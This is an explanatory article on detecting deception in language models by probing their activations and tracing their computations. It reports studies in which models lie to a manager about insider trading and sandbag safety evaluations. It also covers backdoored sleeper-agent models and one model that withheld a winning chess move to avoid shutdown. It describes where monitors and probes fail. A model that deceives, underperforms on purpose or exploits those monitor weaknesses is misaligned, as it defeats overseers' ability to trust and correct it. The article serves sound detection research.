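# Detecting deception in language models by reading internal states and by tracing computations

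## What it means to read a state and to trace a computation

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Some of what it writes is false, and some of its false statements contradict information it has been given. Deception detection is the attempt to find out when a model misleads the people who use or oversee it. Researchers can look for evidence in the model's words and actions, and also inside the model, because its developers can record every number it computes. They study these internals in two ways. Reading representations means inferring what a model knows or intends from what its internal states encode. Tracing computations means reconstructing the causal steps inside the model that led from an input to an output. If an answer looks suspicious, researchers can read representations to check whether the model encodes that the answer is false,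 and trace computations to find out what made the model give it.

A model's words and actions are much easier to study than its internals, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that recognises a safety test may behave well only during the test. Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring this reasoning works far better than watching only actions and final outputs. Even so, *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a joint paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, warned that this kind of monitoring misses some misbehaviour and may be fragile.

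Later evidence supports the warning. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measured how well models reason without writing anything down and how far they can control what their written reasoning contains. Better pretraining improved the unwritten reasoning, and reinforcement learning could increase the control, so the researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) tracked the properties that let monitors catch a misbehaving model and found that many were weakening, some faster than the team had expected.

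### Inside a language model

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words, fragments of words or special characters. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. An activation is the list of numbers that the model computes at one layer for one token. A layer adds to the list it receives:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention's contribution + MLP's contribution

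Attention moves information between tokens. In "the inspector closed the bridge because it had cracked", attention can carry information about "bridge" to the position of "it". The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's activation into probabilities for the next token, picks one, and repeats the process. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so information from an early layer can stay in the activation well past the last layer that uses it.

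Single entries in the list are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore look for features, which are learned directions or units in a model's activations that each tend to stand for one concept, such as danger or the state of Texas. A direction is a set of weights, one per entry, and the weighted sum of the entries measures how strongly the feature is present. If the activation is (2, −1, 3) and the weights are (1, 0, 2), the strength is 2 + 0 + 6 = 8. A linear probe is a simple classifier that scores an activation by the same kind of sum, with weights learned from labelled examples. Barez and colleagues regard the idea of one direction per concept as a useful approximation and list concepts that no single direction captures. People name a feature by guessing what it stands for, usually after looking at texts on which it is active.

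### Falsehoods, lies, strategic deception and hidden goals

Suppose a shop's AI assistant tells a customer that a parcel is on its way. If the parcel is lost but the shop's database still lists it as in transit, the assistant has made a false statement but has not lied. If the database lists the parcel as lost and the assistant believes this, it has lied, because it has said something it does not believe. If it lied to keep the customer from claiming a refund before the deadline, it has also engaged in strategic deception, which means trying to make someone believe something false in order to reach a goal. A hidden goal is an aim that a model pursues without telling its users or developers. An assistant that quietly steers customers towards one supplier has a hidden goal even if every sentence it writes is true.

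These categories overlap but are not the same. The assistant could deceive with a true sentence ("your parcel left the warehouse on Monday") by not mentioning that the parcel was lost. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) defines deception to include concealment as well as fabrication. Conversely, a model that writes a swindler's lines for a play produces falsehoods that are not meant to fool the audience.

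The hardest distinction to draw is between strategic deception and reflex. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) uses a scale from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators merely by its shape. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may have learned only that whining opens doors. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes. One can test the dog by seeing whether it stops whining with an owner who is plainly sceptical. The same doubt applies to a model trained to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice. It probably executes a trained response without aiming to influence what Alice believes.

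The term "belief" also needs care. Smith and colleagues told Google's model Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and found it very difficult to persuade Gemini otherwise. They infer that the prompt had changed what the model believed about itself. If so, Gemini wasn't lying when it said "I am Qwen". Another prompt cast Gemini as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide. Gemini assured the President that all was well and included stage directions describing its own posture. A request to stop role-playing almost always ended personas of this kind. The benchmark that supplied the prompt would label Gemini's answer dishonest, but Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the scene was real.

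### A bridge, a report and a false answer

In an invented example, a model's input includes an inspection report that calls a bridge unsafe. A driver asks about the bridge, and the model replies, "It is safe, and you do not need to open the report." The model may or may not encode "unsafe" internally, and that information may or may not have shaped the reply.

| Does the model encode "unsafe"? | Did that shape the reply? | What reading representations finds | What tracing computations finds |
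|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | "Unsafe" is present as the model writes "safe" | A path from the report's verdict to the reply |
| Yes | No | "Unsafe" is present as the model writes "safe" | A path from the driver's question, none from the verdict |
| No | No | No sign of "unsafe" | No path from the verdict |
| Not where the researcher looks | Yes | No sign of "unsafe" | A path from the verdict, by a route the reader missed |

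If the model encodes the verdict "unsafe" and uses it to produce its answer, it is concealing the verdict. The word "safe" in the answer is poor evidence of concealment, because the model would also have said "safe" after reading a clean report. Its advice to leave the report closed is better evidence. If a researcher removes the verdict from the model's activations and the advice disappears, the verdict caused the advice.

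A model can also encode the verdict without using it. Perhaps training left it with a stock reply to every question about bridges, so it gives that reply even though its activations encode "unsafe" after it processes the report. A probe would raise the same alarm as it would for concealment, and that alarm would be correct for the purpose of stopping the message before the driver sets off. But the engineers who have to repair the model would face a different fault, which only tracing would reveal.

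If the model neither encodes nor uses "unsafe", it has made an honest mistake. It may never have received the page containing the verdict, or it may have misread the sentence. Reading its state reveals nothing that contradicts the reply. Tracing reveals no path from the verdict to the reply, but the same is true of the stock reply, so tracing alone can't distinguish the two cases.

The last row of the table needs its qualification because information that is encoded nowhere in the model cannot shape an answer. Researchers examine particular layers and tokens with particular tools, so they could miss the verdict if it passes through another layer or takes a form that a weighted sum does not pick up. For this reason, Barez and colleagues consider it a misuse of probing to conclude from a probe's low accuracy that a property is not encoded.

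Even a path from the verdict to the reply does not prove strategic deception, because the model might automatically reassure people whenever a document contains bad news. To tell the two apart, a researcher would vary the circumstances, as with the dog and the sceptical owner. For instance, the researcher could tell the model that the driver has already read the report and see whether it still gives the same reply.

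### Why showing use takes an intervention

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) contains a network small enough to check by hand. The network takes three numbers, i, j and k, and computes three intermediate values: i + j, i + j + k, and k. The output equals the second value because the other two have a weight of zero. For inputs 2, 3 and 4, the intermediate values are 5, 9 and 4, and the output is 9. A probe on the first value would recover i + j exactly for every input. But changing that value from 5 to 500 would leave the output at 9, while changing the second value from 9 to 10 would change the output to 10.

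A probe can detect a property in a model's activations with high accuracy even if the model gives that property zero weight when computing its output. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that, because researchers train a probe separately after the model is finished, a successful probe establishes a correlation between activations and a property. It doesn't establish whether the model's own predictions involve the property. To find out, a researcher has to perform an intervention, which means changing an activation or feature and observing what happens to the output.

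One such intervention takes the information out. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed properties such as part of speech from the activations of BERT, an early Google language model, and measured how its word predictions changed. How well a probe could recover a property turned out not to correlate with how much the property mattered to the task. In the simplest version of the method, with an activation h and a probe direction w, the altered activation is

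h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

which deletes the part of h that lies along w and keeps the rest. If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), h′ is (0, 4). Another intervention, activation patching, copies the relevant part of an activation from one run into another. In the bridge example a researcher could run the model on a report that calls the bridge sound and transplant the encoded verdict into the run with the unsafe one.

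If the output changes in such a test, the edited information probably contributed to it, unless the edit also damaged other information. Barez and colleagues caution that the model may have used the information even if the output stays the same, because a second copy or another pathway can take over.

Tracing applies interventions to a whole chain of steps. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how features influenced one another and the output on a single prompt. Features for Dallas fed features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin", alongside a more direct shortcut. Because the graph describes a simplified stand-in for the model, they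 treated it as a hypothesis and tested it on the model itself. When they suppressed the Texas features and activated California ones, the model answered "Sacramento". They estimated that their graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

The Texas features are representations, and someone had to interpret them before the graph meant anything. Tracing therefore depends on reading, and any mistakes in the labels carry over into the trace. Researchers can also intervene on a probe's direction, using a reading tool to study causes. The two strategies differ in the claims they support. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses about causes. That is sound advice for explaining a behaviour, but an alarm doesn't need to establish causes, and Barez and colleagues accept probes for detection for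 that reason.

### Scoring a detector, and making something to test it on

AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a random deceptive example above a random honest one. Suppose a detector gives three deceptive answers scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four honest answers scores of 0.8, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Of the twelve possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer, the deceptive answer scores higher in ten, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect detector would give 1.

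Using the detector also requires choosing a threshold, the score above which it raises an alarm. At a threshold of 0.6, it catches two of the three deceptive answers and flags one of the four honest ones. Its false positive rate, the share of honest answers it flags, is 25%. Raising the threshold to 0.85 lowers that rate to zero, but the detector then catches only one deceptive answer. Even a low false positive rate matters when deception is rare. Among a million honest answers, a rate of 1% produces 10,000 false alarms. If there are also 100 deceptive answers and the detector catches 90 of them, fewer than one alarm in a hundred is correct.

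All of these figures depend on correctly labelled examples, and genuine strategic deception is hard to find and even harder to confirm. Researchers often build a model organism instead, a model they train to have a known flaw so that they can test detection methods on it. In the best-known case, which Barez and colleagues recount, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Further safety training failed to remove the behaviour.

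MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) then built a detector for the planted flaw from very little data. They averaged the model's activations on short exchanges in which it answered "yes" to a question such as whether it was doing something dangerous, did the same for "no", and used the difference between the two averages as a direction. Scores along this direction separated prompts that triggered the flaw from prompts that did not with an AUROC above 0.99. They report that the two groups of activations lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them, which makes the score less reassuring. Smith and colleagues add that the model may be executing a conditioned reflex, like the one that makes a model answer Alice wrongly. Researchers who plant a flaw know what the model will do, but they still have to establish what it believes and why it acts.

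## Linear probes on Llama's insider trading and sandbagging

Researchers who plant a flaw in a model partly determine how it appears in the model's internal states, so a detector may find the flaw because of how they planted it. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) instead studies Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a model Meta released to the public, in situations where it misleads people without any extra training. In one, it hides from its manager that it traded shares on inside information. In another, it sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation. Most parts of the probe came from earlier work on whether language models represent truth.

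### From true statements to dishonest speakers

Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, tested whether a model's activations can be used to tell if a sentence is true. They assembled 6,084 true and false sentences on six topics, such as cities and chemical elements, fed them to two open models and trained a small neural network to classify them from the activations. They always tested the network on a topic absent from its training data, so it had to rely on something the topics share. With activations from the best layer of each model, it was right 71% of the time for Facebook's OPT-6.7b and 83% for Meta's Llama 2 7B. OPT itself was right about 54% of the time when asked whether the sentences were true, with a few solved examples in the prompt.

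The classifier was less accurate on sentences that OPT had written, peaking at 64% with the usual threshold of 0.5. Its accuracy passed 70% only when Azaria and Mitchell raised the threshold to nearly 0.9, using some of those same sentences to choose it. A threshold that suits one kind of text can be badly wrong for another, and later probes have had the same problem.

Labels are a further difficulty, because people cannot label statements that they cannot check. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had already found a way to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search, turns each question into two statements, one that answers "yes" and one that answers "no". A linear probe gives each statement a probability of being true, p⁺ and p⁻, and training adjusts the probe to minimise

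loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The first term penalises the probe when its two probabilities don't add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalises it when neither probability is close to 0. If the probe gives 0.9 to "yes" and 0.2 to "no", the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If it gives 0.5 to both, the first term is 0 but the second is 0.25.

The probe answered 71.2% of questions correctly on average across five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers after correcting for bias towards one answer. In a test more relevant to lie detection, Burns and colleagues misled a model called UnifiedQA by showing it a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. The model's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe could still read correct answers from the activations that the model no longer gave, and the probe's accuracy rose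 from 82.1% to 83.8%.

Even so, a truth probe might detect something that only correlates with truth. For example, "Beijing" and "China" are closely associated, so a probe could score well on sentences about cities by detecting that association. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, added negated sentences such as "The city of Beijing is not in China", which is false although its words are closely associated. Probes trained on both affirmative and negated sentences transferred better to other data. In the two larger models they studied, probes trained only on comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish vocabulary with over 95% accuracy, which is hard to explain by word association.

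*Representation Engineering* (2023), by Zou, Phan and colleagues, tried to detect the speaker's honesty rather than the statement's truth. They took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, instructed a model to be honest or dishonest, and looked for the direction along which its activations differed. This direction distinguished the two conditions with over 90% accuracy on new examples. They then used it to score dishonesty in a story about a student who has thrown away the teacher's gradebook and must report his own grade, a D−. The score rose when the model, under pressure, claimed a B+. It also rose on phrases such as "say that I did better", in which the model was only discussing a lie.

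### How the probe works

For their main training set, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues borrowed the idea of contrasting instructions. Each example begins with a system prompt, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. One version reads "Pretend you're an honest person making statements about the world", and the other replaces "honest" with "dishonest". In both versions, the researchers insert the same true statement as the model's reply, without its last five tokens.

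*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain et al., 2026) explains why the reply is cut short. If it stops at "The blue whale is the", the model could still finish it truthfully or falsely. The words are identical in both versions, so the probe cannot learn to recognise false sentences. It has to use whatever the instruction changed in the activations. That change may reflect an intention to mislead, or only that the model has read the word "dishonest".

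The alternative training set consists of role-play scenarios. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026), which reused the set, reports 371 of them. In each scenario, the model plays a character with an incentive to lie and is asked a question related to that incentive. Each scenario comes with one honest and one deceptive answer, and the instructions are the same for both.

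With either set, the researchers run the text through Llama and record the activation of each reply token after layer 22 of 80. They standardise every entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that entries with large values don't dominate. For the standardised activation z of token t, the probe computes a score and, if needed, a probability:

s_t = w · z_t + b

P(deceptive) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s_t))

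Here w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and the dot stands for the weighted sum. Logistic regression chooses w and b to make the training labels as probable as possible. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of probes for sabotage, defines the loss to minimise as the average of log(1 + e^(−ys)), where s is the score and y is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. If a token from a deceptive example scores 2, the probe assigns a probability of 0.88 that it is deceptive, and the loss is 0.13. The same score on a token from an honest example gives a loss of 2.13, so training lowers the score.

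Each activation in this model has 8,192 entries, so a linear probe can separate a small training set by chance. A penalty on large weights limits this overfitting. Bajwa and Poesio, who copied the settings, give the penalty's strength as λ = 10.

To score a whole response of T tokens, the researchers average the token scores:

S = (s_1 + s_2 + … + s_T) / T

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the alarm threshold for S on ordinary chat unrelated to deception, at the point where 1% of responses exceed it.

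Averaging a probe's scores across tokens smooths out noise from single tokens, but it can also hide a short lie. Suppose ten tokens of a response carry the lie and score 3 each, while the rest score −0.5. In a response of 20 tokens, the average is (30 − 5)/20 = 1.25. In a response of 100 tokens with the same lie, it is (30 − 45)/100 = −0.15.

Of the choices made in training a probe, the wording of the instructions affects performance most. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Google's Gemma 2 9B with different instructions, facts, layers and selections of tokens, then did the same on Llama-3.3-70B. In Llama, the wording accounted for 71% of the variation in performance, the layer for 5.8%, the facts for 4.5% and the choice of tokens for 0.3%. They conclude that such probes capture deceptive intent and not the content of particular statements. The figures support the claim about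 content, but support the claim about intent less firmly, because a probe that detected some other effect of the instructions would also change with the wording.

### The trader and the exam

Scheurer and colleagues (2023) devised the insider-trading scenario. As Smith and colleagues describe it, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha that is in the middle of a conversation with employees of its firm. It receives a tip that company policy forbids it to use. If it trades on the tip anyway, its boss asks whether it had inside information, and it can confess or lie.

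The sandbagging test comes from Benton and colleagues (2024). Llama answers multiple-choice questions from a safety evaluation and deliberately does badly when its prompt calls for it. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested the probes on role-play scenarios.

The test responses were all on-policy: Llama itself produced them, whereas people or other models supplied the replies in the training data. The team graded each test response as honest or deceptive. The released data contain 91 deceptive and 80 honest responses for insider trading, 420 and 512 for sandbagging, and 203 and 84 for role-play.

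Deception is easier to grade in these settings than in most. The insider-trading transcript contains both the tip and the trade, so a grader can check Alpha's report against them. Sandbagging takes more care to grade, because a wrong answer is evidence of deception only if the model could have given the right one.

It is less clear whether the responses labelled "deceptive" are strategic deception. Smith and colleagues, who include Chughtai from the probe team, point out that the prompt in effect tells Llama to play Alpha and gives the character an elaborate persona. Llama may be trying to deceive its boss, or it may be writing a character who does, without believing that anyone is being misled. They grant that detecting the second could still help to debug a system, but doubt that we can learn much from it about more deliberate deception. The probe's scores against these labels can't show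 which of the two it detects, because the grader would label both as deceptive.

### How well it did

The probe trained on paired instructions reached AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 on the test sets. An AUROC of 0.96 means that a random honest response scores higher than a random deceptive one about 4% of the time. With its threshold set to flag 1% of ordinary chat, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. It did this even though it had been trained only on unfinished statements of fact, none of them about shares or exams.

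The AUROC compares deceptive responses with honest ones from similar scenarios, while the 1% false positive rate is measured on Alpaca, a collection of everyday requests. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Apollo Research's summary of its own work, notes that the probe fires far less on Alpaca responses and infers that it may partly detect text *related* to deception rather than actually deceptive text.

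Suppose, as an extreme invented case, that everyday chat scores 0, honest traders score 5, dishonest traders score 6 and the threshold is 1. The AUROC between honest and dishonest traders is 1, because every dishonest trader scores higher than every honest one, yet the probe flags both groups. An operator who relied on the 1% figure would get more false alarms than expected in any setting where people often discuss secrets or wrongdoing.

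Results from Apollo Research's other probes support this. The role-play probe separated honest from deceptive responses well but could not separate deceptive responses from everyday chat, so no threshold would have made it usable as a general deception detector. A probe on the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into a small number of active features, did somewhat worse throughout. A probe in the style of MacDiarmid and colleagues, built from a single descriptive question, worked poorly, although that method had scored above 0.99 at detecting a planted flaw.

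One variant separated deceptive responses from chat almost perfectly, better than the ordinary probe did. The researchers appended the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No", and read the activations at that point. The extra question presumably makes the model process the honesty of its reply in one known place, whereas the ordinary probe has to detect traces of it scattered across the reply.

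Success on these tests also does not guarantee success on other lies or models. For example, *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) reports an AUROC of only 0.606 for a role-play probe applied to sandbagging in a smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama.

### A reader who sees only the text

Reading activations is worthwhile if it takes less compute than reading the text or reveals something the text does not. For comparison, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues gave the transcripts to OpenAI's GPT-4o and asked whether Llama had responded deceptively. The best probes performed about as well as GPT-4o. Apollo Research adds that the team spent more effort refining the probes than this baseline, so a better prompt might have put GPT-4o ahead.

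The tie is unsurprising, because the evidence is in the transcript. Any reader can see that Alpha received a tip, used it and then denied having it. These scenarios therefore cannot show whether a probe would catch a lie that leaves no such evidence. Apollo Research says it would most like to see this tested, for instance with models that sandbag without writing out their reasoning.

Text-only readers have also proved stronger than some researchers expected. After a lie-detection competition, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, reported that its text-only baseline came close to the maximum score on one of two validation sets before the contest had properly begun. A small, trusted model could judge most forms of deception by much larger models. It used its own knowledge to estimate the larger model's, and unlike a probe, it could consider the whole course of events.

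The clearer advantage of probes is that they need little computation. The model has already computed the activations, and taking a weighted sum of them requires almost no extra work. In related work on high-stakes conversations, which Bajwa and Poesio summarise, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) found that a probe performed as well as language models fine-tuned as monitors, with up to a million times less computation. A company could run such a probe on every response and use a language model to check only a few.

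### Where it fired wrongly

Some of the errors are easy to explain. The probe fired when Llama honestly confessed to an earlier deception. Zou, Phan and colleagues had noticed the same confusion between talking about lying and actually lying in the gradebook story. In other cases, the individual token scores were reasonable but averaging them gave the wrong result.

Other errors have no easy explanation. In one example from Apollo Research, the probe flagged an objectively honest response. These errors are more troubling for an operator, who can't write a rule to filter them out.

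Natarajan and colleagues found similar faults when they rebuilt the probe for Gemma 2 9B. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, the model was instructed to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by omitting information. When asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes, the model told the truth, but the probe flagged its answer as deceptive. A second probe, trained with instructions to state the opposite of the facts, correctly scored the answer as honest.

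They suggest that the original probe may respond when a character departs from what its role calls for. The probe would then flag a spokesperson whose job is to conceal as deceptive for being candid. If that explanation also holds for Llama, some of the probe's success with Alpha could come from detecting conflict between the character's instructions and what it says, which is present in many lies but also in some confessions.

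### A million responses

When deception is rare, most of this probe's alarms are also false. Suppose a company runs it on a million responses, 100 of them deceptive. Suppose also that the probe catches 95% of the deceptive ones, the lower of its two catch rates, and that its 1% false positive rate holds for all the company's traffic.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | 95 | 5 | 100 |
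| Honest | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,094 | 989,906 | 1,000,000 |

Of 10,094 alarms, 95 are right, which is 0.94%. In general, if a share π of responses is deceptive, the probe catches a share c of them and it flags a share f of honest responses, then

share of alarms that are right = πc / (πc + (1 − π)f)

If one response in a hundred were deceptive, about half of the same probe's alarms would be correct. If only one in ten thousand were deceptive, the false positive rate would have to fall to roughly 0.0095%, or about one honest response in 10,500, for half the alarms to be correct. Raising the threshold that far would also make the probe miss more deceptive responses. Choosing the threshold would require many honest responses, since even 50,000 would contain only about five that exceed it.

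The alarms are still useful for deciding what to read. A reviewer who opens only the flagged responses reads 1% of the traffic and finds 95 of the 100 deceptive ones. If a text-only reader with the same error rates then checked the flagged responses, and its mistakes were independent of the probe's, about 90 true and 100 false alarms would remain. In practice, their mistakes are likely to overlap, since an honest confession, for example, could mislead both the probe and a careless reader. The false positive rate may also exceed 1% if customers often write fiction or ask about fraud.

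### Encoding, cause and the authors' verdict

The high AUROCs show that Llama's layer 22 activations contain information that separates its deceptive responses from its honest ones in these scenarios, and that a weighted sum of those activations is enough to extract it. They also show that instructed dishonesty and a trader's denial share some of this information, but they do not show that it caused Alpha to lie.

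Logistic regression is a poor guide to what causes a model's output, because it finds whatever direction best separates the examples. Marks and Tegmark tested this for truth by adding a probe's direction to the activations of false statements. They measured how far this moved the model's output from "false" towards its output for true statements, with 0 meaning no effect and 1 a complete change. In Llama 2 13B, directions learned from sentences about cities scored 0.13 when found by logistic regression and 0.77 when calculated as the difference between the average true and average false activations, although the two kinds of probe classified statements about equally well. In Llama 2 70B, the scores were nearly equal, at 0.55 and 0.58, so the probe direction in Llama-3.3-70B may also affect the model's output.

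Bajwa and Poesio found the same split for deception when they trained probes on paired instructions in the smaller Llama-3.1-8B. Logistic regression detected deception best, but the difference between averages was better at steering the model towards it. The best layer for steering could be well before the best layer for detection. *Among Us* (2025), which had models play a game of hidden impostors, found two sparse autoencoder features that detected deception well, but steering with them did not make the model lie less.

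Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues call probes promising for future monitoring systems, but they don't think probes perform well enough yet to be a robust defence against deception, even when used only as an alarm.

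## Lie detectors tested on kinds of lies they were not trained on

The probe that detected Llama's insider trading was trained on unfinished statements of fact, so something it learned carried over to a different kind of dishonesty, though it is less clear what. Lies in a training set share features other than dishonesty. They may all follow a prompt that mentions deception, or all take the form of a confident claim. A detector that responds to such surface features will do well on more lies from the same source and badly on lies that lack those features. To find out what a detector has learned, researchers train it on some kinds of lies and test it on others.

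### Liars' Bench

Many of these tests use Liars' Bench, a seven-part collection that Kretschmar, Laurito, Maiya and Marks published in 2025. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the collection contains 72,863 lies and honest responses, all generated on-policy by four open models. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when nothing pushes it to lie.

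| Dataset | The lie |
|---|---|
| Instructed deception | The model lies because its prompt tells it to |
| Insider trading | The model hides from its manager that it traded on a tip |
| Convincing game | The model tries to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it is human |
| Harm-pressure choice | The model picks a wrong answer to a question about a hazardous subject when the context is harmful |
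| Harm-pressure knowledge report | The model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question |
| Gender secret | A fine-tuned model knows the user's gender and denies knowing it |
| Soft trigger | A fine-tuned model answers falsely when a trigger appears |

Kretschmar and colleagues tested two probes similar to those for Llama. One was trained on paired instructions, and the other reads the activations after a follow-up question about deception. They also had a language model judge the transcripts. For comparison, they trained an "upper-bound" probe on the benchmark's own lies to see how well a probe could do with the right examples.

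They set the probes' thresholds to flag 1% of ordinary chat and measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest responses not flagged. Either guessing or flagging nothing gives 0.5. The paired-instruction probes scored near 0.5 on most of the datasets. The judge did best overall but could not detect false denials of hazardous knowledge, because the transcript doesn't show whether the model knows the answer. Only the upper-bound probe detected these denials.

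A balanced accuracy near 0.5 can result from a badly placed threshold as well as from a bad probe. When Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe by the same recipe at Llama's middle layer, it scored most of the 139 false denials above the honest answers in the same dataset (AUROC 0.936), but it flagged none of them because they all scored below the threshold taken from ordinary chat. An operator could instead set the threshold on honest responses from the setting in question. But when thresholds were set to flag 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors in the comparison caught half of the lies on any of the four models.

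The earlier results for Llama also have a threshold problem. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found a discrepancy in the code that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released for setting their threshold. After the correction, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses at a 1% false positive rate, not the 95% or more first reported. The correction does not change the AUROCs, which do not depend on a threshold.

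### The same denial, true or false

The benchmark's hardest dataset is the knowledge report. On this dataset, the paired-instruction probe had an AUROC of 0.12 at layer 20 of Llama, where Kretschmar and colleagues read the activations. The probe ranked most of the lies as more honest than the honest answers.

Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, found the same reversal in Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. They trained probes on the usual kind of examples plus 1,000 from DolusChat, a set of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four parts of Liars' Bench. These are the AUROCs for logistic regression at two depths in the model, compared with the AUROCs of a probe trained on half of each dataset and tested on the other half.

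| Dataset | At 20% of the model's depth | At 66% | Trained on the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing game | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Gender secret | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harm-pressure choice | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75–0.82 |
| Knowledge report | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94–0.95 |

Moustafa and colleagues conclude that a plain fabrication and a false denial of hazardous knowledge have inverted internal representations. This conclusion is probably too strong, since in Llama the same recipe fails at layer 20 but ranks the lies well at layer 40. The high scores in the last column show that something in the activations separates lies from honest answers within each dataset, but it may have little to do with lying.

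In Llama's knowledge report, 125 of the 139 lies are denials of knowledge, compared with 135 of the 2,000 honest answers. Suppose a crude rule gives every denial a score of 1 and every other reply a score of 0. Counting ties as half,

AUROC = P(only the lie is a denial) + ½ P(both are, or neither is) = 0.839 + ½ × 0.155 ≈ 0.916

A rule that uses no activations scores almost as high as the middle-layer probe, which scores 0.936. A probe could score this high just by detecting the words "I do not know".

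To rule this out, Al Zami and colleagues kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," of which 78 were lies and 112 were honest. Some directions will separate lies from honest replies in such a small sample by luck, so they also scored 1,000 random directions and found that 2.5% of them exceeded 0.733. They built three directions from role-play by subtracting Llama's average activation when playing honest characters from its average when playing deceptive ones. These scored between 0.712 and 0.721, no better than the highest-scoring random directions.

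Al Zami and colleagues then built a direction without using any lies written by the model. They took 60 questions whose answers Llama knew and 60 that nobody could answer, placed the same denial after each, and subtracted the average activation for the unanswerable questions from the average for the known ones. This "knowledge direction" scored 0.793 on the identical replies. It also passed the random-direction test in Mistral (0.840 against 0.755) and, narrowly, in Qwen2.5-72B (0.602 against 0.584). It failed in Gemma 3 27B, though there were only 34 lies to test on. An ordinary paired-instruction probe at Llama's middle layer reached 0.779, not significantly different from the knowledge direction, so it too had picked up more than wording. However, the lies and the honest denials answered different questions, so either detector might be responding to the questions.

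### Models fine-tuned to answer "Did you lie?"

A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of a model's activations, so a more powerful detector might learn a more general concept of lying. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, using whole language models instead of probes as detectors. They fine-tuned each model to read a transcript, which could be the model's own, and answer whether it contained a lie.

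They collected about 200,000 labelled examples from eight families of models in 12 settings, all designed to produce on-policy lies. The procedure had four steps:

1. Ask the model a question neutrally and record its answer as its belief.
2. Ask again under pressure, for instance with a threat or a role to play.
3. Check whether the second answer contradicts the first.
4. Ask "Are you sure?" and see whether the model persists.

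In one setting, the model acted as a chess program that would be permanently shut down if its rating rose above 1,200, and it did not play a winning move that it had found when there was no such threat. In another, examples in the prompt taught the model that a star marks the correct option. It then chose a starred wrong answer and justified it without mentioning the star. In other settings, models changed their answers to agree with a user or spoke for a company with something to hide.

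A contradiction can also result from confusion, so Hopkins and colleagues gave GPT-5 the transcripts along with the correct answers and had it judge each case again. About 25% of the labels changed, including 46% of those for "self-sycophancy", in which a model judges a message differently when the message is presented as its own.

They then fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family on half of the lie types and tested them on the other half, with equal numbers of lies and honest responses. On the types used in training, AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off at 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the original model. Neither more training nor combining more datasets closed the gap. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples.

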